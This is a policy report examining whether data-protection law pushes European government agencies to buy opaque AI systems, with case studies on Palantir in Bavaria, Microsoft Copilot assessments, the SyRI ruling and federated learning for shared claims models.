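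The auditors asked who had developed the 287 systems in use or on trial. The organisations had built 115 (40 per cent) entirely themselves, bought 83 (29 per cent) and developed 57 with others. Another 13 fell into none of these groups, and the developer of the remaining 19 was unknown. Building was therefore more common than buying in a country where the GDPR applies in full. This counts against the idea that data-protection law generally stops agencies from developing their own systems, but the law could still have caused some of the 83 purchases.

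The inventory cannot show how many, because nobody asked the organisations why they had bought a system or what they would have done otherwise. The published figures also do not separate systems that use personal data from those that don't. If agencies bought far more often when personal data were involved, that would be some evidence for the critics.

The figures for high-risk systems are the nearest substitute. The organisations rated 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk under the AI Act, and had built 17 of these entirely themselves. High-risk systems thus make up 15 per cent of the self-built systems and 8 per cent of the others. If legal pressure drove agencies to buy where the consequences for people are greatest, one would expect the opposite. This evidence is weak because high-risk systems need not use much personal data and the organisations rated their own systems. Three organisations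 put fingerprint-matching systems into three different risk categories, though they may have used them for different purposes.

All the figures are self-reported, and the auditors did not check whether they were correct or complete. Agencies also hardly chose some of the systems. UWV, the Dutch agency for employee benefits, reported ten systems in use. The government later told parliament that UWV had switched off three of them and removed them from its list, and that all three were AI components of widely used software for planning work and sharing documents, such as Jira, Confluence and Trello. Counting systems also gives a model used by a few inspectors the same weight as an assistant used by thousands of staff.

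Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 per cent, were in the government's public algorithm register. Organisations did not have to register every system, so this does not mean that they were hiding the rest. UWV had registered all four of the systems it used in services to clients. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government reported that the register had grown from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000.

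The auditors also interviewed 11 organisations about obstacles. Some said that differing interpretations of when they may share data can slow development. Others mentioned shortages of staff, money and computing power, poor data, and the growing work of accounting for what they do. The reasons organisations gave for ending experiments included weak predictions, a lack of capacity and negative advice from the legal department. An organisation that ended a project on legal advice might have bought a system instead, but the auditors did not follow up on whether any did.

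In an earlier letter to parliament, the Court of Audit pointed out that agencies do not always know enough to use the leeway the GDPR gives them, and the cabinet at the time accepted this. This is uncertainty rather than prohibition, in the terms used earlier. The government also told parliament that legal departments advise the organisation's leadership, which makes the decision.

#### A newer count, for generative AI

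Generative AI is different. Between February and June 2025, Hoekstra and colleagues found 81 uses of it in Dutch government by searching public sources and the algorithm register and sending out a survey. Most were bought, though the researchers give no exact number. At least 44 relied on a model from an American company, and for another 34 the model's origin was unknown. Even when the direct supplier was Dutch, the underlying model often came from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft or Google. An agency's supplier may therefore be unable to examine the model either.

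This sample is not representative, and municipalities account for 42 per cent of it, while the Court of Audit looked only at central government. The comparison is still useful because the GDPR's rules on training were the same in both periods, so they can't explain why buying is more common among the generative systems. The technology is a better explanation. A small team can build a model that predicts errors in claims, but no benefits agency could afford to train a leading language model, whatever the law allowed. The change has also been fast. TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI* reports that an earlier scan, in 2024, found 266 uses of AI in Dutch government, only eight of them generative.

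### Other reasons for closed purchases

Data-protection law might explain why an agency buys a system instead of building one. It does much less to explain why outsiders cannot inspect that system, because the code, test results or design choices that the supplier keeps secret contain little or no personal data.

Lack of skills and lack of money are strong rival explanations for why agencies buy systems rather than build them. The Norwegian auditors counted lack of competence among the greatest obstacles to AI, and the Dutch organisations said much the same. One team leader told Hoekstra and colleagues that they needed three development laptops but had no budget for them. A team like that will probably buy whatever system the organisation can get through an existing contract.

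Existing contracts are another reason to buy. Hoekstra and colleagues found that many organisations choose suppliers they already deal with, for instance because the product fits their office software. In such cases the agency may never compare products on how easy they are to inspect. An agency may also acquire AI without knowing it. One organisation told the Dutch auditors that this was becoming a real possibility because IT systems increasingly contain a substantial AI component. An agency that does not know about the component has no impact assessment or contract terms for it, and cannot tell an auditor that it exists.

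Trade secrecy and weak bargaining help explain why bought systems stay closed. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* found both in Germany, Italy and Spain, but all three countries apply the GDPR, so comparing them can't show what would happen without it. American cities make a better comparison because state and sector laws protect some of their records, but no law like the GDPR covers all the personal data they hold.

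For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 US states about six predictive programs in areas such as policing and criminal justice. From the answers, they could almost never work out what policy judgments a program contained or how well it worked. The agencies often had no adequate records of how a program had been designed and tested, which was a bigger problem than excessive claims of trade secrecy.

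The study is old, and it covers programs the researchers picked because they were widely used. It does show that agencies end up with systems the public can't examine even where the GDPR doesn't apply. That makes it more likely that many European agencies would have ended up with such systems without the GDPR, but it does not rule out that the GDPR increases the number that do.

A purchased system can also be open. Hoekstra and colleagues describe GEM, a chatbot that answers residents' questions on the websites of 25 Dutch municipalities. A company built the technology, but the municipalities insisted on owning the product. They develop it as open source, so outsiders can read the code. Municipal staff write the answers and keep them in a shared library, and one impact assessment covers all the participants.

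The municipalities had to settle who held the intellectual property and what guarantees an open-source supplier could give, and they have spent two years looking for a better legal structure than a contract held by one city. Few agencies would manage this much work alone. GEM is now moving to generative AI. If the model writes the answers itself, nobody will be able to read them all in advance, so the chatbot will be harder to inspect even though its owners and the GDPR have not changed.

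### Palantir and the Bavarian police

German police forces' use of software from the American company Palantir has caused one of the best-known disputes about closed systems in European government. Bavaria's system, VeRA, is a version of Palantir's Gotham, which was already running in the states of Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia. VeRA lets officers search several police databases at once, including case files and the list of wanted persons, and shows connections between people and events.

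The case is a useful test of the four questions about cause, although it falls mostly outside the GDPR because police work has its own data-protection rules. In response to a question from two Green members of the Bavarian parliament, the state government said that two firms besides Palantir had met three of the tender's requirements (Adjei and Schulze, 2022, *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem*). In its press release on the award, the government maintained that only Palantir had met the criteria as a whole (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2022, *Herrmann*). The government's answer does not explain where the other two fell short or whether their software would have been easier to inspect, so it is unclear whether the police turned down a more inspectable product.

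The recorded reasons have little to do with privacy. The contract was worth about €5 million a year for five years, and suppliers had to meet three requirements: an average turnover of at least €5 million a year, an average staff of at least 50, and a working installation with at least 100 users at a German security authority. These requirements protect a buyer from a supplier that might fail, but they also favour firms that other police forces have already chosen.

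A restriction on training could not have caused the purchase, because VeRA does not learn from data. The government told the two members that it offers no machine learning and produces no probabilities or conclusions of its own. Police analysts set the rules by which it combines data, and the system logs each step. If this is accurate, the police can check which records the system connects and why, the part that most concerns the public, more easily than they could with a trained model. The supplier's code is the closed part. The police would probably have bought the same product under laxer data-protection law.

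Data protection gave the government a reason to demand more access to the software. The interior minister cited data security and data protection when announcing that an independent German research institute, such as a Fraunhofer institute, would examine the complete source code before the police used the software. The contract lets the state repeat the examination at regular intervals. Palantir's staff may do maintenance only on police premises, with a police employee present. The state may end the contract at once if the company breaks a clause against spying.

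This is deeper access than most agencies get from a supplier, but the reviewers were only to look for malicious code and back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in). A clean result would reassure people who fear that data might leak to the United States. It would not show whether the police connect the wrong people or run searches for purposes the law does not permit. The installed program must also match the code the reviewers read, and the government left it to them to check this, possibly in a laboratory test.

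Usage records have revealed police uses of the system that reading its source code could not have uncovered. According to *Palantir*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, the Bavarian police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025. More than twenty of those uses were for purposes such as property crime, rather than the serious threats that politicians had cited to justify the system.

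Bavaria also shows that a buyer still needs a legal basis for using the system. The state awarded the contract in March 2022. Two months later, its government cited several general provisions of police and criminal procedure law as grounds for using the system, and said a special provision that parliament had not yet passed might also provide grounds. The broadcaster DW reports that in 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court essentially declared indiscriminate automated data evaluation under Hesse's law unconstitutional. The civil-rights group GFF, whose lawyer calls such tools "black boxes", has since filed new complaints against Hesse and Bavaria. The court had not decided either complaint when DW reported on them.

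The dispute has affected later purchasing plans. Heise online's *Phantom Palantir* reports that the German federal government wants to assemble its own analysis system from separate modules, partly in response to criticism of proprietary algorithms. Heise online's *Palantir under pressure* describes several European firms that now offer alternatives and advertise source code that customers can audit. With these alternatives available, a police force that buys a closed product today would find it harder to argue that it had no choice.

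### Office assistants

An office assistant is a chatbot that helps staff search, summarise and write documents. Many organisations began providing one because their employees were already using ChatGPT on their own. Microsoft's Copilot is the most obvious product for an office that runs on Microsoft software.

A ban on training with the agency's own records would make almost no difference here, because the assistant's language ability comes from vast amounts of general text, which ten years of benefit claims could not replace. Officials told Hoekstra and colleagues that they chose well-known suppliers because of existing contracts and a good fit with existing software. Some had looked at open-source alternatives, including European ones, but in mid-2025 thought they were not yet good enough.

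In the record, data protection appears only as an objection to buying. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that an impact assessment had found Microsoft 365 Copilot not yet compliant for use in central government, though talks about remedies could change this. Without the GDPR, Dutch ministries would probably have bought Copilot sooner.

Other Dutch public bodies do use Copilot, but their entries in the public register are confusing to outsiders. The municipality of Zeist and the national media regulator registered it as a high-risk AI system, while five other organisations put it in the lowest-impact category for algorithms. Both ratings could be right, because the risk depends on what staff use Copilot for, but readers can't judge without knowing those uses. Agencies could publish them without revealing personal data or Microsoft's secrets.

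### Running an open model on the agency's own servers

Data-protection rules can also push agencies towards systems they control more fully. The GDPR allows an agency to send personal data outside the European Economic Area only if the European Commission considers protection there adequate, the parties have put suitable safeguards in place, or a narrow exception applies. Even inside Europe, each company that receives the data adds to the agency's legal work. An agency can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, on its own servers.

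A cloud supplier with European data centres can also solve much of the transfer problem, so the law does not force agencies to host models themselves. But several Dutch organisations have built their own assistants. The defence ministry has DefGPT and Amsterdam has ChatAmsterdam. The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) is extending the use of Robin, which its *De JenV AI Radar 2026* (2026) presents as a safe and responsible alternative to ChatGPT.

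The central government's IT provider, SSC-ICT, runs Vlam-chat, whose name stands for "safe local AI models" in Dutch. Three ministers described it to parliament in *Feitelijke vragen Commissie Digitale Zaken bij Jaarverslagen, Slotwetten en Verantwoordingsonderzoeken* (Herbert, Heerma and van Weel, 2026). In an April 2026 survey of 285 people, users gave it an average score of 7.1, and 77 per cent said it made them more efficient. The ministers planned a wide rollout in the second half of 2026. As of June, however, staff were not yet using it for work with confidential or privacy-sensitive information, where local hosting matters most.

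Crediting the GDPR with these systems should require as much evidence as blaming it for closed ones. The ministers call Vlam-chat a "sovereign" alternative, which suggests that they also want to depend less on American companies. But privacy clearly played some part. One official told Hoekstra and colleagues that the organisation had worried about what happened to the data staff typed into ChatGPT, and had decided to offer a safe alternative instead of a ban.

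Agencies now lose little quality by choosing an open model. The best open-weight models, many of them from Chinese developers, are only some months behind the best closed ones. That gap should rarely matter for summarising letters or searching a handbook, though an agency would still have to test how well a model handles the agency's language and subject. The Dutch officials' mid-2025 judgment, which concerned European models in particular, is therefore a poor guide to what an agency could run today.

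The Netherlands is also developing its own language model, GPT-NL. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the first customers are trying out early versions on local infrastructure, and that the developers want the model to handle highly sensitive information safely.

Hosting a system can require new infrastructure. One organisation that Hoekstra and colleagues interviewed had almost run out of room in its data centre, and would need water cooling and special power connections to add more chips. A small municipality could hardly host a system alone, but it could use a shared government service if that service's mandate allows it. Some existing support centres may serve only central government.

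If an agency can manage this, open weights make its system much easier to inspect. Its staff can query the model as often as they like, on real files, without sending those files to anyone. They can keep the exact version that was in use on a given day, so an auditor can later repeat a disputed result. With a cloud product, the supplier may have changed the model by then. The auditor can also examine the parameters directly and run tests without the developer learning which ones.

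The public gains much less from this, since people outside the agency can examine the model only if they know which one it is. The ministers did not name the models behind Vlam-chat when they described it to parliament. Someone who knew the name could download the weights, but still would not have the agency's instructions to the model, the documents it searches or the records of how staff used it.

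Open weights also leave the training data hidden unless the developer publishes it separately, which many don't. A large language model has billions of parameters, which are much harder to interpret than the forty weights of a simple claims model. If an assistant summarises disability files less accurately for claimants who write poor Dutch, the agency can measure this on its own machines. But it usually can't find out which texts the model learned this from, or whether the developer knew of the problem before releasing the model.

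## Using data-protection law to get information from a supplier

To meet its duties as controller, an agency that buys a closed product needs facts that only the supplier has. The GDPR gives the agency, the regulator and the claimants several ways to ask for these facts at different stages of buying and using the product.

### From the tender to a claimant's complaint

An agency that wants to buy a scoring model should be able to get information from the supplier through the impact assessment. To write one, it has to find out which data the product uses, where the supplier stores them, who else receives them and how long they are kept. The supplier has no duty to answer before there is a contract, but it wants the sale, and the agency can truthfully say that high-risk processing may not start until the assessment is finished. If the agency signs first, it has to ask the same questions after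 the supplier has been paid and has less reason to answer.

When the supplier handles claims on the agency's behalf, it is a processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR requires a binding contract. The supplier may use the data only on the agency's documented instructions, needs the agency's permission to bring in subcontractors, and must help with the impact assessment. It must also give the agency the information needed to show that the supplier is meeting these obligations, and allow audits and inspections by the agency or an auditor the agency chooses.

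This audit right exists only if the supplier is a processor. If the agency runs the product on its own servers and the supplier never sees a claim, Article 28 doesn't apply, and the agency has to negotiate for any information about how the supplier built the product. The right also doesn't cover data that the supplier uses for its own purposes, because the supplier is a controller for that use. Even where the right applies, it concerns the handling of personal data. A supplier could refuse to show its model's parameters by arguing that they are unrelated to that handling. The agency would then need a specific reason to insist, such as a suspicion that the supplier had trained the model on the agency's claims.

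Article 30 of the GDPR requires both the agency and the supplier to keep records of processing. The agency's record covers its purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and, where possible, the deletion periods. The supplier's record covers less, and the GDPR obliges the supplier to show it only to the regulator, so an agency that wants to see it should require access in the contract. Neither record contains error rates, but both can help an auditor decide what to investigate, such as a transfer to a country that is listed in the supplier's record but not mentioned in the contract.

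The data-protection authority has stronger powers. Under Article 58, it can obtain from controllers and processors all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which weakens the objection that disclosure would help competitors. But the agency can't make the authority investigate, and the authority doesn't have to share everything it learns.

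The last right belongs to the people affected, who can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision.

### What a claimant can ask, and what happens to trade secrets

The leading ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically scored her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had used. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company owed her a better explanation. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the court's decision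 because it thought the company had already done enough.

She went back to court. The Vienna court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data led to the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

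The Court of Justice held instead that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form that they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. A controller can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The Court suggested that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The right covers the person's own result as well as the general mechanism, which largely settles the older dispute over individual explanations, at least for fully automated decisions.

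For most claimants, this is more useful than a formula. A benefits office might tell someone that the system would not have rejected the claim if the declared rent had matched the landlord's figure, which the claimant could then contest. Such a statement is much less useful to an auditor, who would need roughly what the Vienna expert had asked for, including other people's scores, to check whether it is true.

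Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. As a rule, Austrian law denied access where it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see, so a company may still be able to keep a secret from the person it scored.

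Dun & Bradstreet is a private company, but the provision the Court interpreted also binds public controllers. An agency that lets a purchased system decide claims on its own owes claimants the same explanation. It can't give one if the supplier has never told it how the system reaches its results, so it should get that information before signing the contract.

The right may be weaker in practice for people who deal with a public agency. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislators restrict it to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. An agency may also argue that a decision isn't automated because a caseworker makes it. That argument has limits. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies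 heavily on it. It is less clear whether a flag that leads only to a check affects a claimant seriously enough to count as such a decision. A Dutch court considered the effects of such flags in 2020.

### SyRI, where secrecy counted against the state

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned the System Risk Indication (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked files from several public bodies and gave points for each risk indicator it found. If the total passed a threshold, analysts reviewed the case and could issue a risk report. The report marked a person as worth investigating and could stay in a register for up to two years. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they did not cover.

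A coalition of civil-society groups sued the state, claiming that SyRI used deep learning and data mining. The state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The court couldn't tell who was right because the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, saying that people might adjust their behaviour. The court assumed, based on ministers' statements, that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the legislation would permit it.

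The secrecy made it harder for the state to justify the system. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that interferes with private life must show that the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court agreed that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to have such an instrument. But nobody outside the state could check its claim that it had validated the model, or whether the model made links based on low income or an immigrant background. The court took the risk of such links seriously because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The state pointed out that analysts removed false positives by hand, but this did not persuade the court because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

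The state had made an impact assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied, but none for individual projects. The court saw no good explanation for the missing assessments when there had been only five projects. It concluded that SyRI was insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and ruled that the provisions governing the system had no binding effect.

The court also held that a risk report significantly affects the person's private life, even if no investigation follows. It did not decide whether such a report is an automated decision under the GDPR, but a claimant flagged by a similar model can cite the ruling to argue that it is.

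The Dutch state ran SyRI itself, so the case involved no supplier's trade secrets. The court's reasoning could still matter when agencies buy closed systems. The state lost although it knew how its model worked and could have told the court. An agency whose supplier had never explained the product would have even less to offer in its defence.

The court based its judgment on human-rights law, which it interpreted with the help of data-protection principles. It expressly did not decide whether SyRI broke particular articles of the GDPR, and it declined to order the state to disclose the risk models to the claimants. The claimants stopped the state from relying on the SyRI provisions, but they did not learn how the system chose people.

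### What the Dutch government got from Microsoft

The best example of a buyer using impact assessments to get information is the Dutch government's long dispute with Microsoft. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) describes three assessments the consultancy made for the justice ministry. They covered diagnostic data, which record how people use the software, but not the contents of documents. The consultants analysed the traffic the programs sent, so they didn't have to rely on Microsoft's descriptions.

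They found several differences between the two. Microsoft offered a setting called "Neither", which it said would stop the installed Office programs from sending diagnostic data about their use. In the tests, this setting differed little from the one above it, and Microsoft then explained that it always collected two other types of diagnostic data. At least three Office apps for iPhones and iPads sent usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predictive profiling, and Microsoft hadn't told users.

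By then, an earlier assessment had led to changes. Microsoft had published extensive documentation of the diagnostic data from the installed version of Office, adapted a tool so that users could see what their own computers sent, and let administrators reduce the amount sent. In a new agreement covering 300,000 government workplaces, it agreed to act as a processor for most of the Office services and cut the number of purposes for which it could use the data from eight to three. The government also obtained audit rights and committed to a yearly independent audit with a published summary.

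Whether the new terms applied depended on the supplier's legal role. They did not cover data from Windows 10 and the mobile apps, because Microsoft regarded itself as the controller for that data. The ministry advised avoiding the apps for the time being and setting Windows to its lowest level of data collection.

#### The same method, applied to Copilot

Five years later, SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the team that manages the government's largest software suppliers, reported that a government assessment of Copilot had found four high risks. They arose mainly because Microsoft was not open enough about how it processed personal data. People could not fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations had too little insight into the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments. The team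 advised against using Copilot for the time being but said that small, controlled trials could continue.

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, published its own 213-page assessment. According to Computable, SURF said it would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four risks. Microsoft therefore knew what it had to do to reach these customers.

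The company replied with a letter, which Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft promised that by 4 April 2025 it would describe more precisely which kinds of data Copilot generates about its use, provide a guide for people who request their data, and generally delete diagnostic data after 18 months. It also offered to discuss how customers could evaluate the accuracy of what Copilot writes about people. In *Microsoft Update*, De Ranitz later wrote for the company that it had met the commitments early and that all its commercial customers would benefit.

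The assessors were less satisfied, and Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two of the four risks as low and two as medium, partly because nobody could yet verify some of Microsoft's measures. The medium risks were the 18-month retention period that Microsoft had offered as a solution and the possibility that Copilot could produce inaccurate or incomplete information about people.

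PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the consultants intercepted Copilot's network traffic and counted 208 types of diagnostic event. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five scientific papers with different titles, all of which referred to the same stored article. They also examined a filter that limits what Copilot will write about people at work. Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not switch it off or adjust it. Some of Microsoft's planned improvements were confidential.

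In May 2026, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reported on Microsoft's behalf that a further reassessment had left the advice unchanged. Public bodies could still use Copilot responsibly, and the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft maintains that the product complies with the GDPR.

Data protection clearly caused some of this disclosure. Microsoft wrote in its letter that it made the commitments because of the impact assessment, and that written reason from the time is better evidence than critics have for most of the purchases of closed systems they blame on the GDPR. But the disclosures are mostly about how data about Copilot users is handled, and the published findings contain little about how the underlying model was trained. The accuracy rule came closest to allowing inspection of the model itself, because it gave the assessors a legal reason to test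 Copilot's answers.

SLM Rijk also began assessing Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy. It suspended this work because the Dutch method did not suit a general-purpose assistant, a problem that more openness from Microsoft would not have solved.

#### Why a small agency could not do this alone

The Dutch team negotiates for the whole of central government. SLM Rijk's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* explains that the 2019 terms are part of the highest-level agreement with Microsoft. Government bodies that buy under this agreement get the terms automatically, and lower-level contracts cannot change them. The team's work now also covers Google, Amazon and European cloud providers, according to NL Digital Government, the government's website on digital policy.

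A benefits office with 400 staff could not afford months of traffic analysis or pressure Microsoft by threatening to leave. Privacy Company advised organisations outside central government to negotiate through an umbrella body or to base their own assessments on the published ones. Both approaches work best for products that many public bodies use. A model that scores housing claims may have only a few public customers in the country, although its supplier is probably also smaller than Microsoft and more anxious to keep them.

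### What the EU's model clauses add

If a supplier trained its model on other people's records, the GDPR gives the buyer little help in finding out where that data came from. It also gives little help with design choices, such as the threshold for a flag. The buyer has to ask for this information in the contract. The European Commission has published model contractual clauses for this, which a public body can attach to an ordinary purchase contract. There is one version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for other systems.

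O'Connell's *Beyond the Buzzwords* describes the clauses as building blocks for procurement staff. They cover technical documentation, instructions for use, logs, human oversight and the quality of the training data. For the benefits agency, documentation of the training data could reveal that the model had learned from claimants in a country with quite different rules on housing support. Good logs could let an auditor reconstruct how the system had treated a disputed claim. Article 28 doesn't guarantee the agency either this documentation or these logs.

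In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, Sanchez-Graells is much more sceptical and calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". The high-risk version requires a system transparent enough for the buyer to "reasonably understand" how it functions, but the annex for the necessary measures is blank, as are the annexes on human oversight, accuracy and security. Buyers must complete them or refer to technical standards, many of which did not exist yet. Sanchez-Graells expects suppliers to have the advantage in that process. Very few buyers have the skill to fill in the annexes well, and those that do have little need for the model clauses.

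The lighter version also has no default terms on compliance and audit, so a buyer who starts from it may not notice that they are missing. In the high-risk version, the clause on explanations is meant to produce a technical account of the system's output. That may not be enough for an agency that has to give claimants an explanation they can understand under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The clauses do not cover GDPR duties, so the buyer still needs a separate processor contract.

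Sanchez-Graells was writing about the 2023 version of the clauses, drafted while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. Later versions may differ in detail, but the objection about skills would apply to any template. An agency can still use the clauses as a checklist, as O'Connell suggests, if someone on its staff can say what a good answer would look like. For a claims model, that person might use the blank annex to require the supplier to provide error rates for each group, the full list of variables and a month's notice of any change to the model.

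### Assessments nobody reads and audits nobody orders

All of this depends on the agency doing the work, and often it doesn't. Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud* reports a warning from the Netherlands Court of Audit that two-thirds of Dutch public cloud services lacked proper risk assessments. The same government had Microsoft's network traffic analysed, so a country can evidently have one excellent assessment team while many of its offices buy software without a serious assessment.

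An assessment can also become a formality. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a template that public bodies can adapt when they assess Microsoft's own product. It broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator, and Microsoft tells customers that they remain responsible for the result. A small municipality may well find it helpful. But staff who fill in the form from the supplier's documentation will not discover errors in that documentation like those the Dutch testers found in 2019.

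Outsiders benefit from an agency's assessment only if they can read it. Two Danish state agencies, Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, have published their 245-page assessment of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), which they updated within three months of the first version. Other agencies can reuse such a document, and journalists can compare it with what the supplier tells its customers. If an agency doesn't publish its assessment, outsiders have to try a freedom-of-information request, which the agency may refuse.

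Agencies can easily neglect their audit rights because these cost nothing until used. An inspection takes money, technical staff and some idea of what to look for. An agency that bought a product because it lacked these will probably accept whatever certificate the supplier offers. The Dutch government's commitment to a yearly audit is a sensible precaution because nobody has to justify or budget for each inspection separately. Smaller agencies that use the same product could share the cost of an auditor.

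A buyer can press a supplier hardest by refusing to use the product until it gets answers, but this works only if the buyer can manage without the product. According to Digital Watch, the Dutch tax administration is moving much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud despite privacy concerns and criticism in parliament. The responsible state secretary told lawmakers that no European alternative met the technical, legal and functional requirements. The tax administration keeps its legal rights to information, but Microsoft now has less reason to fear losing the contract if it answers slowly.

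## Training a shared model without moving the records

An agency that wants to build its own model may have too few records to train it. Suppose the benefits agency has only 1,000 claims that caseworkers have checked, while two neighbouring agencies have 3,000 and 6,000. The simplest solution would be to copy all 10,000 claims into one file, which an auditor could later open, but each agency would be disclosing its claimants' details to the other two and would need a legal basis for doing so. Federated learning lets the agencies train one model together by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own records.

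### How the training works

*Tech dispatch federated learning* (2025), a joint report by Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD) and the data-protection supervisor for EU institutions (EDPS), describes how federated learning usually works. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains it on local records and sends back the new parameters, or only the changes to them. The coordinator combines these into one model and returns it to the sites. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds, or until the model performs well enough.

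The standard way to combine the results is a weighted average, in which each site counts in proportion to its share of the records. For three sites, the formula is:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃

Here w₁ is a parameter's value after training at the first site, n₁ is the number of records at that site, and n is the total number of records. The coordinator repeats the calculation for every parameter in the model.

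One parameter in the claims model might be the coefficient for a recent change of address, which determines how much a move raises a claim's score. The three agencies learn values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and they hold 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the records. The combined value is:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.65

Suppose that the first agency has labelled many of its claims wrongly and sends −4.0 instead of 0.2. The combined value falls to 0.23, so an agency with a tenth of the records has cut the coefficient by almost two-thirds. Nobody would find 0.23 suspicious by itself, but a coordinator who can read the three separate values will notice the −4.0 immediately and can ask the agency about it.

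### How secure aggregation hides the error

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a server that received each site's updates separately could partly reconstruct the training data or infer who was in it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

A simple version uses random numbers called masks. Each pair of agencies secretly agrees on a mask, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. In the table, the mask is 5.00 for the first and second agencies, 2.00 for the first and third, and 9.00 for the second and third. Before applying the masks, each agency multiplies its coefficient by its share of the records.

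| Agency | Weighted value | Masks | Number sent to the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (with the error) | −0.40 | +5.00 and +2.00 | 6.60 |
| Second | 0.15 | −5.00 and +9.00 | 4.15 |
| Third | 0.48 | −2.00 and −9.00 | −10.52 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |

The coordinator receives only the last column. The masks cancel in the total, which is correct, but the coordinator can't tell from the three separate numbers which agency made a mistake, or even that there was one. If the first agency had correctly sent 0.2 and the third had wrongly sent 0.1 instead of 0.8, the total would again be 0.23. If those two agencies had also happened to share the mask 1.58 instead of 2.00, the coordinator would have received exactly the same three numbers.

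Real systems draw masks from a much larger range. They also need a way to recover when a site drops out partway through a round, because its masks then no longer cancel.

The agencies know slightly more than the coordinator, since each can subtract its own contribution from the total. The first agency could work out that the other two average 0.70, compared with its own −4.0, so it is in the best position to discover its mistake. If there are only two participants, each can calculate the other's exact update. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, secure aggregation then doesn't protect them from each other.

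### What an inspector loses and keeps

| What an inspector may want | Pooled records | Federated learning | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training records together | Available | Not available | Not available |
| One agency's records | Available | At that agency | At that agency |
| One agency's updates | None exist | From the coordinator, if it keeps them | Only from the agency, if it keeps a copy |
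| The final model and the code | Available | Available | Available |
| Logs of the training | In one place | Spread across the agencies | Spread across the agencies |
| The source of an error | Search the pooled file | Compare the updates, then visit one agency | Visit the agencies in turn |

The lack of a pooled file matters most for errors that show up only when someone compares the agencies' records. One agency may count a late form as an error, while another counts only overpayments. Each set of records looks fine alone, but the model learns a mixture of two definitions. The AEPD and EDPS acknowledge that nobody can check the data as a whole or compare one source with another, and that it may be hard to judge a source's credibility. They suggest partial substitutes, such as a technique that finds the entries two datasets have in common without exchanging the datasets. The agencies could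 use it to count the claimants they share.

The same report says federated learning improves accountability and auditability, because each controller can oversee how its own records are used. This does make it easier for an auditor to check which organisations have had access to claimants' files, but finding out why the model gives high scores to people who have moved house is harder than with pooled records.

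Secure aggregation also interferes with a common defence against manipulation. Someone who feeds false data into training at one site can bias the whole model, and the AEPD and EDPS recommend looking for sites whose updates differ sharply from the rest. A coordinator that receives only totals can't make that comparison without additional techniques.

Keeping the records separate limits what the public can inspect much less than what auditors can. The public would not have had access to a pooled file of benefit claims anyway, and the agencies can still publish the code, the list of variables and the error rates.

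### Why the agencies still need a legal basis

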